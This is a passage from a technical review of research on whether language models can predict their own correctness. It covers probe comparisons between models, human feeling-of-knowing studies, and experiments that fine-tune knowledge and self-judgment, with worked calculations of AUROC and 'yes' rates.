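A predictor that sees the response can grade it, and knowing the subject helps. Qwen scores higher than Llama on this exam (83.5% against 78.3%), and it was far better than Llama at judging Llama's own responses. A difference of that size in subject knowledge could hide any benefit Llama gets from judging itself. Removing the response takes away Qwen's grading advantage and makes the test match J.

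Given only the question, the two predictors performed almost equally well, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, because always predicting "correct" would have been right about 83.5% of the time for Qwen and 78.3% for Llama, slightly better than any of the four question-only predictors.

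The AUROC figures are more informative. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's correctness by 0.031, but Llama was worse than Qwen at predicting Llama's by 0.006, so the average advantage of self-prediction was about 0.013. A similar test with two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, gives an average of 0.009, so any self-prediction advantage in both tests is tiny.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor on the records of eight models. Given only the question, it was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one model's record. In ten of the exam's subjects, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than five points, so other models' results in those subjects are a good guide to how the next one will do.

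Even so, the near-tie doesn't show that the predictors relied on wording, because Qwen could have used self-knowledge to make predictions about Llama. When the researchers asked whether Llama would get a question right, Qwen could have estimated whether it would get the question right itself and predicted the same result for Llama. This would work as long as the two models usually get the same questions right and wrong.

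### Questions on which models disagree

A hypothetical example shows how well such a substitute can work. Llama and Gemma, an open model from Google, each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40 questions, both are wrong on another 40, and only one is right on the remaining 20. Suppose Gemma can perfectly predict which of its own answers are right but has no information about Llama. If it uses its own correctness to predict Llama's, its predictions will be right for 80 questions, with an AUROC of 0.80.

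In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of agreement has hidden real self-knowledge in earlier comparisons. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Each probe received the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written any answer. A self-probe used the target's own hidden states, while an external probe used those of another model that had read the same question. Both were trained on the target's results.

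The three main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers also included an embedding model, which turns text into numerical summaries and doesn't answer questions. They used three sets of trivia questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K).

On the full test sets, external probes did about as well as self-probes in mathematics and, for two of the three models, on factual questions. Gemma's self-probe did better on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best external source for predicting the other two models, so its advantage may have come from better representations in general. Even the embedding model was only slightly behind the self-probes on factual questions.

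Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If two models were each right 60% of the time and their errors were unrelated, their results would match on only 52% of questions. A probe on Gemma's hidden states could therefore predict Llama's results either by detecting features that make a question hard for models in general or by detecting whether Gemma itself was going to succeed. Results on the full test sets cannot show which of these the probe detects.

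Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the target and the external model had opposite results. If they had trained only on these disagreements, an external probe could have learned to detect whether its own model succeeded and predict the opposite for the target.

On these questions the self-probes did better for all three models on all three factual datasets, by a statistically significant margin that the paper summarises as about 5%. This percentage is the share of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

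(self-probe AUROC − best external AUROC) / (1 − best external AUROC).

If the external probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the self-probe has an AUROC of 0.534, the self-probe scores 0.034 higher. The external probe is 0.50 short of a perfect score, so the self-probe has closed 6.8% of that gap. This does not mean that it made 6.8% more correct predictions.

In a later run, the researchers added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another external source. Averaged over each network's layers, the self-probes of the three original models were still ahead on factual questions by 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine differences were statistically significant. At the best layers, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.08. It was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. This pattern is consistent with the signal coming from looking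 up a fact, which models seem to do in their middle layers.

In mathematics, the self-probes had no consistent advantage on the disagreements, and on GSM1K they often did worse. The researchers suggest that a mathematics problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any capable model can detect, whereas gaps in factual knowledge differ from model to model. The GSM1K result is less certain than the others because it is based on only 142 to 216 disagreements.

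The self-probes performed poorly in absolute terms on these questions. The published differences and percentages imply that in the run with Qwen-3-32B, the self-probes of the three original models had AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on the full sets. Ashuach and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty, because models tend to disagree on questions near the limits of what they know. The signal specific to one model ordered these questions barely better than chance, and most of the AUROC on the full sets came from questions on which the models agreed.

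Another objection is that hidden states might look different for these borderline questions in a way that happens to favour a model's own probe. The researchers reply that such a shift should weaken both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes weakened substantially and the self-probes kept an advantage. The results support this reply only modestly. For Gemma on TriviaQA, they imply that the self-probe fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 and the best external probe from about 0.73 to 0.50. Both lost more than 0.2, and the losses differ by less than 0.02.

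The choice of questions also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. In the invented case, Gemma's report of its own correctness predicted Llama's with an AUROC of 0.80 over all 100 questions. On the 20 disagreements it would be wrong every time, and its AUROC would be 0. A real external probe that partly detects its own model's success would score lower for the same reason, so the self-probe could score higher than it even if the target's hidden states contained no private information. The difference would still be evidence that models carry private information about their own correctness, but it would be less clear which model's information produced it. A third model whose answers weren't used to choose the questions would provide a fairer comparison.

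Ashuach and colleagues also checked how much of the signal depends on the names in a question. They replaced each question with "This text discusses" and a list of its names and nouns, then trained new self-probes on these sentences. The new probes recovered 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on the factual datasets, but fell to chance on GSM1K, where words like "savings account" have little to do with how hard a sum is. The factual result fits the wording explanation, because fame is a surface feature. But the probes used the target model's own hidden states, so they may have detected how familiar a name was to that model rather than how famous it is in general.

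### A probe's signal and a stated judgment

A probe learns from thousands of questions whose answers researchers have already marked right or wrong. Its success means that someone with those marks can extract a prediction of correctness from the model's hidden states, but the model's own "yes" or "no" may depend on other things. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, asked models to state their confidence before answering, and probes on the same models' hidden states predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did.

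Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the two signals inside open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, using its hidden states as it prepared to answer. They trained a second to predict the confidence the model would state when asked to rate its chances without answering. Both probes predicted well, but they relied on almost unrelated directions in the hidden states. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

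This probably overstates the separation. The two probes used hidden states from different prompts, and probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated predictions if the features they use tend to occur together. Miao and Ungar also compared two directions within the prompt that asks only for confidence: the average difference between high- and low-confidence cases, and the average difference between high- and low-accuracy cases. Their similarity reached 0.26, so stated confidence may draw partly on the accuracy signal.

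They also showed that stated confidence can change while knowledge stays the same. Adding the confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states raised its average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 48% to 88%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. In these tests, the model rated its confidence without answering the questions.

The advantage in *Masked by Consensus* therefore concerns information available inside a model, which J might not use. Ashuach and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and propose altering the signal to see whether the accuracy of the model's answers changes. A similar experiment could test whether J depends on the signal by checking whether altering the signal changes J.

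### What comparisons between models can show

If an outsider predicts a model's correctness as well as the model does, that supports the wording explanation only if the outsider can answer few of the questions itself. This makes sBERT a good outsider and Qwen2.5-72B a poor one. But an outsider that knows very little may also miss features of the question, so a model that beats sBERT may only be better at reading the question. It's hard to avoid both problems, because judging how hard a trivia question looks depends partly on knowing which names are obscure.

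When a model's own hidden states have an advantage, they contain something that those particular outsiders could not get from the question. It might be an answer the model has retrieved, or only a signal that the name is familiar. Testing more questions on the same models would not settle which, because models tend to know more about famous people, and questions about famous people also look easier. To separate how a question looks from what the model knows, researchers have to change the model's knowledge and keep the question the same.

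## The view that models judge by familiarity and consistency

J might depend on the model's own state without depending on whether its answer is true. A model may say that it can name David Soul's home city because it has read a lot about him, or because it names the same city every time, even if that city is wrong. Familiarity and consistency usually accompany correct answers, so a model that relied on them would often predict its own correctness well. An outside reader of the question could not fully reproduce its predictions, because models differ in what is familiar to them.

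Psychologists developed this idea to explain why people often feel sure that they know a name they can't recall.

### Feelings of knowing in people

In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, to test whether such feelings are accurate. Participants tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest. When they failed, they judged whether they would recognise the answer, then tried to pick it from a short list. Their judgments predicted fairly well which answers they would recognise.

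Hart proposed that people have a memory monitor, which detects whether an answer is in memory before they find it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer disk's directory, which lists files without opening them. The monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. It would also keep working when recall went wrong, so someone who could think only of a wrong name would still sense, correctly, that the right one was in memory.

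Koriat argues that people judge whether they know something by starting to search for it, rather than by consulting a directory of what they know. They rely on whatever comes to mind, such as associations with the words in the question, fragments of a name, or related facts. The feeling of knowing is stronger when more comes to mind and when it comes more easily, even if much of it is wrong. In Koriat's phrase, "if nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow." These judgments are accurate only to the extent that what comes to mind is usually right.

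Suppose two people try to name the principality between France and Spain, and one says "Andorra" while the other says "Liechtenstein". An experimenter in Hart's tradition would accept the first answer but treat the second as a failure of recall and ask that person for a feeling-of-knowing judgment. Koriat objects that this procedure imposes the experimenter's knowledge on the participants. If both names came to mind equally easily, the two people have the same grounds for confidence.

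Koriat also suggests that people who are asked only for a feeling of knowing run a small simulation of the search and observe how it goes. This resembles the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues propose for language models, except that a person could judge from how much the search turned up, without settling on an answer or checking it.

### Familiar problems with unknown answers

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, studied judgments that people make before they have time to search their memory. These judgments are closer to J than Hart's are. Participants saw unfamiliar arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, many of them repeatedly. Each time, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they had chosen to retrieve, and 20 seconds if they had chosen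 to calculate. Correct retrievals earned much more than correct calculations (50 points against 5 in a later experiment with nearly the same method), and wrong answers earned nothing.

Participants were usually able to retrieve the answer when they chose retrieval, and usually unable to when they chose calculation. But practice both makes a problem familiar and teaches its answer, so accurate choices alone can't show whether people were using familiarity or knowledge of the answer. Reder and Ritter therefore varied how often participants saw the parts of a problem independently of how often they saw the whole problem.

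Their second experiment had 18 problems and 200 training trials. Half the problems used multiplication and half used an invented operation, written #. To work out 52 # 34, participants added the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8) and the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplied the two sums together and then by 3 (8 × 6 × 3 = 144), and gave the last two digits, 44. The first experiment had used addition instead, but many participants always chose to "retrieve" and quickly did the sum.

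The researchers mixed in some practised problems with the operation switched. Someone who had often practised 52 × 34 might see 52 # 34. The pair of numbers would be familiar, but this person would have had no chance to learn the answer. Participants chose to retrieve answers to these problems as often as answers to the problems they had practised. Across the experiment, the number of times participants had seen the parts of a problem was a better predictor of their choices than whether they knew its answer.

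In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) tried to rule out one remaining explanation for the results with switched problems. Participants might have mistaken 52 # 34 for 52 × 34 and begun to remember the answer to 52 × 34. Their feeling of knowing would then have come from an answer, though the wrong one.

In the new experiment, a quarter of the trials used problems that participants rarely had to answer. Five times out of seven, the screen went blank as soon as they had chosen between retrieving and calculating. These problems therefore became familiar, but participants had little chance to learn any answer to them. Participants chose to retrieve more often as the total time they had spent on a problem increased, and the rise was about equal for rarely answered and normal problems. Yet they knew the answer on only 9.6% of trials with rarely answered problems,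 compared with 25.9% of trials with normal problems.

Schunn and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which the feeling of knowing does not depend on the answer at all. A stored problem has an activation, A, which grows with practice and fades with time. The chance of choosing to retrieve is

P(retrieve) = N((A − T)/σ),

where T is the person's threshold, σ is the spread of their decisions, and N is the area under the normal curve to the left of the value in brackets. With the σ of 45 that they used, a problem exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance and one 45 points above it has an 84% chance.

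In the model, each number and operation on the screen divides a fixed amount of activation among all the stored problems that contain it. Suppose each has 50 units and divides them equally. A number that occurs in two problems sends 25 units to each, while an operation that occurs in eight sends about 6. When a practised problem appears, it receives 25 + 25 + 6 = 56 units. If the operation is switched, the stored problem still receives 50 from the numbers, so the person feels almost as sure of the answer. Schunn and colleagues found that the model accounted for 85% of the variance in the choices of Reder and Ritter's participants, and 82% on the switched problems. Some of that fit came from giving each person their own threshold. When the researchers scrambled the order of the model's predictions but kept the thresholds, it still accounted for 54%.

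Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording participants' brain activity. Activity 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared differed between trials on which people went on to retrieve the answer correctly and trials on which they calculated it. Activity linked to recollection usually appears after about 400 milliseconds, so these judgments seem to begin before recall does.

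Other evidence comes from experiments in which people see one word of a pair (the cue) and try to recall the other (the target). In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe made some cues more familiar by having participants rate their pleasantness beforehand. This strengthened feelings of knowing but did not improve recall. Having participants generate the targets instead of reading them improved recall but did not change feelings of knowing. But in a third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, exposure to either the cue or the target strengthened the feeling.

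*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) proposes that familiarity and accessibility can both affect a judgment, with familiarity acting first. In this account, if familiarity is high enough, the person keeps searching, and what they find then affects the judgment.

### Consistent wrong answers in a language model

For a language model, familiarity would mean something like how much its training covered the terms in a question. Ashuach and colleagues' probes may have detected this, since they kept much of their accuracy when given only a question's names and nouns. Answer consistency corresponds more loosely to accessibility, because a model with many conflicting associations has a lot of accessible information but low consistency. Consistency is closer to how easily one particular answer comes to mind.

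Fu and colleagues, who cite Koriat as their motivation, tested both kinds of cue on a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained to judge whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 TriviaQA questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. For each of these, they compared J with how many of the 16 answers were the most common wrong one.

| Samples giving the most common wrong answer | Questions | Mean J |
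|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 of 16 | 840 | 0.413 |
| 4 to 6 | 178 | 0.486 |
| 7 to 9 | 71 | 0.571 |
| 10 to 12 | 29 | 0.591 |
| 13 to 16 | 31 | 0.808 |

J's average nearly doubles from the first row to the last, whereas it should be about equally low in every row if J tracked only correctness. From the third row on, the average is above the 0.5 cut-off for "can answer". Across individual questions, however, the rank correlation between consistency and J is a weak 0.24, so consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how the questions rank by J.

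The last row has only 31 questions, so marking mistakes could matter. When a model gives the same "wrong" answer 13 or more times out of 16, the reference list may lack a correct alternative, as ParaRel's lacked "mathematics" for Daniel Bernoulli, and a high J would then be right. The researchers also didn't vary consistency experimentally, so the wording of the questions could have raised both J and consistency. For example, questions that invite one obvious mistake may look easy to any reader.

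### Raising and lowering confidence with context

In a second test, Fu and colleagues put a few words or sentences before each question and measured J and accuracy again. For the David Soul question, related words might be "actor" and "television", and an incorrect related sentence might place his childhood in Denver. They removed any context that contained the reference answer, which left 1,460 questions.

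| Text before the question | Mean J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 0.436 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 0.510 |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 0.397 |

Adding unrelated words lowered J by 0.415, although accuracy rose slightly. The model's average J was 0.19 above its accuracy without any context and 0.24 below it after unrelated words. Incorrect related sentences raised J by 0.173, while accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. Correct related sentences raised J by only 0.078, although they improved accuracy by ten percentage points.

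The odd format of the prompt can't explain all of this, since related and unrelated words came in the same format and J differed between them by 0.490. These results fit Koriat's argument about people, that relevant material raises confidence whether or not it is true. But anyone reading the prompt can also see whether the added text is relevant, so although the experiment shows that J can change separately from correctness, it doesn't show that J follows a cue hidden inside the model. The researchers also didn't measure consistency under each kind of context, so incorrect sentences might have raised J either by making the prompt more familiar or by steering the model towards one particular wrong answer.

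The model judged by more than the amount of relevant text. In the mathematics test, where the researchers revealed the model's own solution bit by bit, J's AUROC rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.67 with half of the solution, 0.74 with three quarters and 0.91 with all of it. If the model had simply become more confident with every added line, it would not have become so much better at telling the problems it had solved from those it had failed, so it must have used the content when there was some to assess. Koriat similarly allows that people may weigh the clues against each other later in a search.

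Fu and colleagues warn that they ran no matching test on the model without judgment training, so they can't tell whether the training created this sensitivity to cues or the base model already had it. Training could easily have created or strengthened at least the sensitivity to consistency. They trained the model to predict whether its answers were right, and on ordinary questions a model's consistent answers are right more often than its scattered ones. This training therefore rewards the use of consistency, and does little to teach the model that consistency misleads on the minority of questions where the consistent answer is wrong.

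The order of processing across the base model's layers doesn't rule out either cue. The researchers scrambled the name in a question, then restored the hidden states one layer at a time to find which layers brought back the original yes-or-no judgment. The effect was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier work had traced factual recall to layers about one-third of the way through. So the model may already have retrieved one or more answers by the time it judges, unlike people given 850 milliseconds to decide. But judgments about right and wrong answers showed the same late pattern, and any yes-or-no reply might depend on late layers, whatever the question.

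### Expected effects of an intervention

Suppose a model gives 16 wrong answers to the David Soul question, 5 of them "Los Angeles" and the rest spread over several other cities. A researcher then trains it to say "Denver", which is also wrong, and it now does so in 15 of 16 samples. If J moved in line with the averages for Fu and colleagues' all-wrong questions, it would rise from about 0.49 to 0.81. Over a set of such questions, with no change in J on the matched controls, D(J) would be about +0.32 and D(Y) would be 0. Training the model to say "Chicago", the correct answer, just as consistently should raise J by a similar amount, and that rise would look like successful tracking.

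Familiarity and consistency don't always change together. The table gives the expected direction of change in J, relative to matched control questions, if J depended on only one of them.

| Change to the model | Correctness | J from familiarity | J from consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns the true answer in place of scattered wrong ones | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| It learns one false answer in place of scattered wrong ones | Stays at 0 | Rises | Rises |
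| It swaps a consistent wrong answer about a very familiar person for the true one | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| It reads more about the person, but nothing that affects its answer | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged |
| It loses a fact about a very familiar person and starts guessing | Falls | Hardly changes | Falls |

The last column also describes a model that simulates its answer and reports that answer's probability. To keep J low after learning a false answer, a model would need other information that counted against the answer, such as a related fact that the training had left in place.

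Facts that the model fails to learn during training can also show whether J follows familiarity or consistency. If J follows familiarity, it should rise about as much on these facts as on the learned ones. If J follows consistency, it should rise less where the model's answers still vary, and as much as on the learned facts where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

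## Teaching new facts and checking the self-assessment

If J depends on what a model knows, teaching it the answers to thousands of questions should raise J more on those questions than on similar ones it wasn't taught. Fu and colleagues taught language models the answers to trivia questions and measured J before and after. They then trained the same models to judge themselves and measured J again.

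### Accuracy rises but self-prediction does not improve

The broadest of these experiments covered seven open models, six of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Each model went through ordinary knowledge fine-tuning and then judgment fine-tuning, and was tested on held-out TriviaQA questions after each stage.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after teaching | AUROC before | AUROC after teaching | AUROC after judgment training |
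|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Teaching raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered AUROC in six. Qwen2.5-3B changed the most, with accuracy rising by 12 points and AUROC falling by 0.220, almost to chance. Before teaching, its self-assessment was "yes" for 32% of the questions it got right and 8% of those it got wrong. Afterwards the figures were 14% and 18%, so a "yes" was now slightly more likely on questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

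Most of the other drops in AUROC are small. With a thousand test questions, chance alone can easily move AUROC by 0.02, and the two smallest models could barely rank questions to begin with. But a second set of runs on the six Qwen models gave similar results. AUROC fell in five of the six, including from 0.724 to 0.519 for the 3B model and from 0.735 to 0.592 for the 7B model. The two largest models again kept nearly all of their ability to rank questions.

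The errors differed between the models. The 7B model wrongly output "no" for 39% of the questions it could answer, up from 20%, while the 32B model wrongly output "yes" for 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%.

Accuracy rose even on questions whose answers the models never saw, most likely because the lesson made them better at producing facts they had already learned. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which distinguishes recalling a fact from recognising one, cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning may mainly teach this skill. It also finds that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training. A model could therefore get better at giving answers without getting better at evaluating them.

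Judgment fine-tuning then raised AUROC above its starting value in every model, and the models kept most of their gains in accuracy. So the first stage had not destroyed the information needed to predict correctness. Judgment training mainly improved the ranking of the questions, and the level of J was sometimes worse than before. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B's judgment was "yes" on 95% of the questions it got wrong, up from 81% at the start.

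Both kinds of training failed on two older Llama-2 models, whose AUROC stayed at exactly 0.5. A Llama-3.1 run with too high a learning rate also failed. The model forgot most of what it knew, and only 8.6% of its answers exactly matched a reference answer, although it predicted its own correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.836.

### Whether the training simply damaged the model

Fine-tuning on thousands of short answers is a crude way to add knowledge, and it might have harmed the models' self-assessment along with other abilities. When Fu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B 5,000 answers in their main experiment, its accuracy on held-out questions fell by more than 12 points. In a related run on a different set of questions, the same kind of training cut the model's accuracy on school-level mathematics problems from 79.8% to 36.8%.

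In the main experiment, held-out AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.519, and the model said it could answer almost every question. But three repeats with different random seeds gave a mean AUROC of 0.627, with little variation between them, so the average fall was 0.06, compared with 0.17 in the single main run. The repeats processed eight examples at a time on each processor and the main run only one, so the main run probably made many more updates to the weights, which may explain the difference. The model's answers were slightly less accurate in the repeats than in the main run, even though it predicted its own correctness better.

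The researchers also tried a gentler way of teaching. They sampled 32 responses to each question from the model itself. If a response gave the wrong answer, they replaced only the words of that answer. In their example, the model writes a few sentences about *Pride and Prejudice* and names Charlotte Brontë as its author. The researchers replace her name with Jane Austen's and train the model on those two words alone, keeping the surrounding sentences as context. This puts less pressure on the model to change how it writes. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a fifth of the ordinary one.

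This method taught the facts better and did less harm. Accuracy on the taught questions rose from 0.680 to 0.966, and held-out accuracy went from 0.672 to 0.679. Held-out AUROC still fell from 0.688 to 0.603. A general loss of knowledge can't explain that drop, because accuracy on the held-out questions didn't fall.

Fu and colleagues describe the gentler method as only mildly disturbing self-assessment, comparing its AUROC of 0.603 with the 0.519 from the main run of ordinary fine-tuning. But the repeats gave 0.627, and the gentler method has no advantage over that. It is a cleaner test, because it affects J without lowering held-out accuracy. It may still have done damage elsewhere, since a version of it lowered accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 79.8% to 65.3%.

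The probability that the model gave to its own answer also became a worse predictor of correctness. On held-out questions, its AUROC fell from 0.730 before the lesson to 0.571 after the gentler lesson, presumably because the training pushed the model towards confident answers whether or not it knew the fact. If J had been a perfectly faithful report of this probability, as Binder and colleagues proposed, its AUROC would have fallen too. The drop in J's AUROC on held-out questions therefore shows that J became less useful, but not that it no longer depended on the model's answer.

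### Taught questions against held-out questions

The comparison between taught and held-out questions avoids this difficulty, because it shows whether J changed on the questions where the model's knowledge changed. Fu and colleagues do not make that comparison, but they publish the accuracy and both error rates for each set, from which one can calculate how often the model said "yes". The calculation below is not in their paper.

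The share of questions given a "yes" is

accuracy × (1 − false "cannot answer" rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false "can answer" rate.

Before the gentler lesson, the model got 68.0% of the taught questions right and said "yes" to 89.1% of those. It got 32.0% wrong and said "yes" to 65.3% of those. The same calculation for the other three cases gives:

- taught questions before: 0.680 × 0.891 + 0.320 × 0.653 = 0.815
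- taught questions after: 0.966 × 0.681 + 0.034 × 0.589 = 0.678
- held-out questions before: 0.672 × 0.878 + 0.328 × 0.683 = 0.814
- held-out questions after: 0.679 × 0.717 + 0.321 × 0.601 = 0.680

| | Taught, before → after | Held-out, before → after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.0% → 96.6% | 67.2% → 67.9% | +27.9 points |
| Share given "yes" | 81.5% → 67.8% | 81.4% → 68.0% | −0.3 points |

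The model learned more than a quarter of the taught set but became less likely to predict that it could answer those questions. This likelihood fell by the same amount on questions about which it had learned almost nothing.

The share of "yes" replies could not have risen by 28 points, because the model already said "yes" to about 65% of the questions it got wrong. Only the remaining 35% or so of the newly learned facts could go from "no" to "yes", which would have raised the share by about 10 points relative to the held-out set. With 1,000 held-out questions, sampling error on the difference is roughly four points either way, so the result is clearly short of even a 10-point rise.

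The two sets are not individually matched and may differ in difficulty, although they come from the same collection. Before the lesson, they differed by less than one point in accuracy and by 0.1 points in the share of "yes" replies. A larger worry is that the shares count only values of J above a cut-off, so the calculation would miss a rise in J from 0.2 to 0.4 on every newly learned fact. The mean of J on each set would show such a rise, but the paper doesn't report it.

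The main run of ordinary fine-tuning supports the same conclusion, even though J moved in the opposite direction. In that run, the model came to say "yes" to nearly every question, whether taught or held out. In both cases, teaching changed how readily the model said "yes" in general, and the change had little to do with which facts it had learned.

This result is expected if J depends on the wording of the question. It counts against the view that J follows familiarity or consistency, at least in a model without judgment training. The taught questions appeared many times in training, and a model that gets 97% of them right must answer most of them fairly consistently, so either cue should have raised J on the taught set. The result counts equally against the idea that J depends on the model's own answer, unless teaching the facts also damaged the model's ability to use that answer, as too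 much training on Claude's responses seemed to do in *Looking Inward*. Editing 200 facts without this kind of training also raised accuracy and lowered AUROC.

### Training the judgment on changing knowledge

Fu and colleagues next tried to make the model's judgment track changes in its knowledge. They kept two separate sets of added weights, one for knowledge and one for judgment, partly because knowledge fine-tuning had mostly altered the network's early and middle layers, while judgment fine-tuning had mostly altered the late ones.

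During the gentler lesson, they saved copies of the knowledge weights at several points. They froze these copies, recorded which questions the model answered correctly with each one, and trained a single judgment component to predict those results across all the copies. The same question could therefore be labeled "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one.

The aim is to penalise a component that judges questions by their wording alone. Suppose there are five saved copies of the model, and only the last two name David Soul's home city correctly. The training loss on each copy is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the component gives to the correct label. A component that reads only the question must give the same probability of a correct answer, J, for every copy. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.67, at J = 0.4, which is barely below the 0.69 it would get at J = 0.5. A component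 that gives J = 0.1 for the first three copies and J = 0.9 for the last two has an average loss of 0.11.

Another reason to use several copies is that the model gets about 97% of the taught questions right after the lesson, so training on the final state alone would mostly reward saying "yes".

With this component, held-out AUROC rose from 0.603 to 0.770, and four runs with different seeds averaged 0.777. J also began to differ between the two sets. By the same calculation as before, the model now answered "yes" to 79.5% of the taught questions and 71.2% of the held-out ones. This gap of about 8 points is much smaller than the accuracy gap of about 27 points, so J only partly reflected what the model had learned.

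Even this partial success is hard to interpret. The component was apparently trained on the taught questions themselves, whose labels changed to "yes" as the lesson went on. It could have memorized that these questions deserve a "yes" without detecting anything about the model's knowledge, or it could have learned that later copies generally know more. In a separate small study, one fixed judgment component kept an AUROC above 0.80 across the saved copies, but on held-out questions it made false "can answer" errors more often with later copies.

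The last training stage had the model reason briefly, say "yes" or "no", and then either answer or explain why it could not. The reward ranged from +2 for a correct answer after "yes" to −2 for a wrong one. Held-out AUROC rose again, to 0.809. But the gap in "yes" replies between taught and held-out questions shrank to about 4 points, mainly because the model now said "no" to more of the taught questions it could answer. J therefore showed less effect of the teaching, even though AUROC improved.

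The benefit was smaller when the researchers repeated the whole procedure on another dataset, Natural Questions. Held-out AUROC rose from 0.629 before any training to 0.647 at the end, compared with 0.585 after ordinary knowledge fine-tuning.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same idea in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They used copies that developers had saved during the original training of three open models, and selected questions that one copy answered correctly and another answered wrongly. Confidence on these questions should be higher for the copy that is right. Their method rates an answer the model has already given, so it does not measure J.

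They showed that an ordinary test can be misleading here by reusing an early copy's confidence scores, unchanged, for later copies. AUROC stayed above 0.8 on the full set of questions. On the questions where knowledge had changed, it was necessarily exactly 0.5, because both copies had the same score for each question.

They then trained a confidence component on early copies and tested it on later ones. On TriviaQA, about 61% to 67% of the time, it gave the higher confidence to the copy that was right, where guessing would score 50%. An early copy did about as well when they asked it to rate the later copies' answers, so much of the success may come from judging which answer looks right, which requires no access to what the later copy had learned.

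Wang and colleagues conclude that training on several copies helps more than training on one. For the model Marin 8B, it raised AUROC on the changed questions from 0.64 to 0.81. However, a rule that only gives later copies higher confidence than earlier ones scores 0.78 on the same questions. On the measure that removes the advantage of favoring later copies, the improvement was less than two percentage points in all three models.

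Another of their experiments helps explain why the problem is difficult. They trained one component on two copies of the model at once, with correct labels for the first copy and random labels for the second. The component's performance collapsed on the second copy but did not suffer on the first. So a component can judge one state of a model well using features that carry no information about the next state.

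Results in mathematics are more encouraging. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) compares a confidence predictor trained while a model was improving with one trained only afterwards. The first was more accurate in seven of eight settings, although it too rated finished responses.

### Three lessons in a row

A system in use would keep learning after its judgment was trained. To imitate this, Fu and colleagues split the 5,000 questions into three parts and trained the model on them one after another, with each round continuing from the previous round's model. They trained a judgment component after the first round, then froze it in one version and retrained it after every later round in the other. They used the same 1,000 held-out questions for testing throughout.

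| After round | Held-out accuracy | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, retrained | False "can answer" rate, frozen | False "can answer" rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.659 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 0.688 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 0.661 | 0.754 | 0.797 | 0.752 | 0.195 |

The frozen component's AUROC fell slowly, by 0.044 over two rounds, while the retrained component's did not fall. Even after the second round, the frozen component ranked questions better than the original model had before any training, when the AUROC was 0.688.

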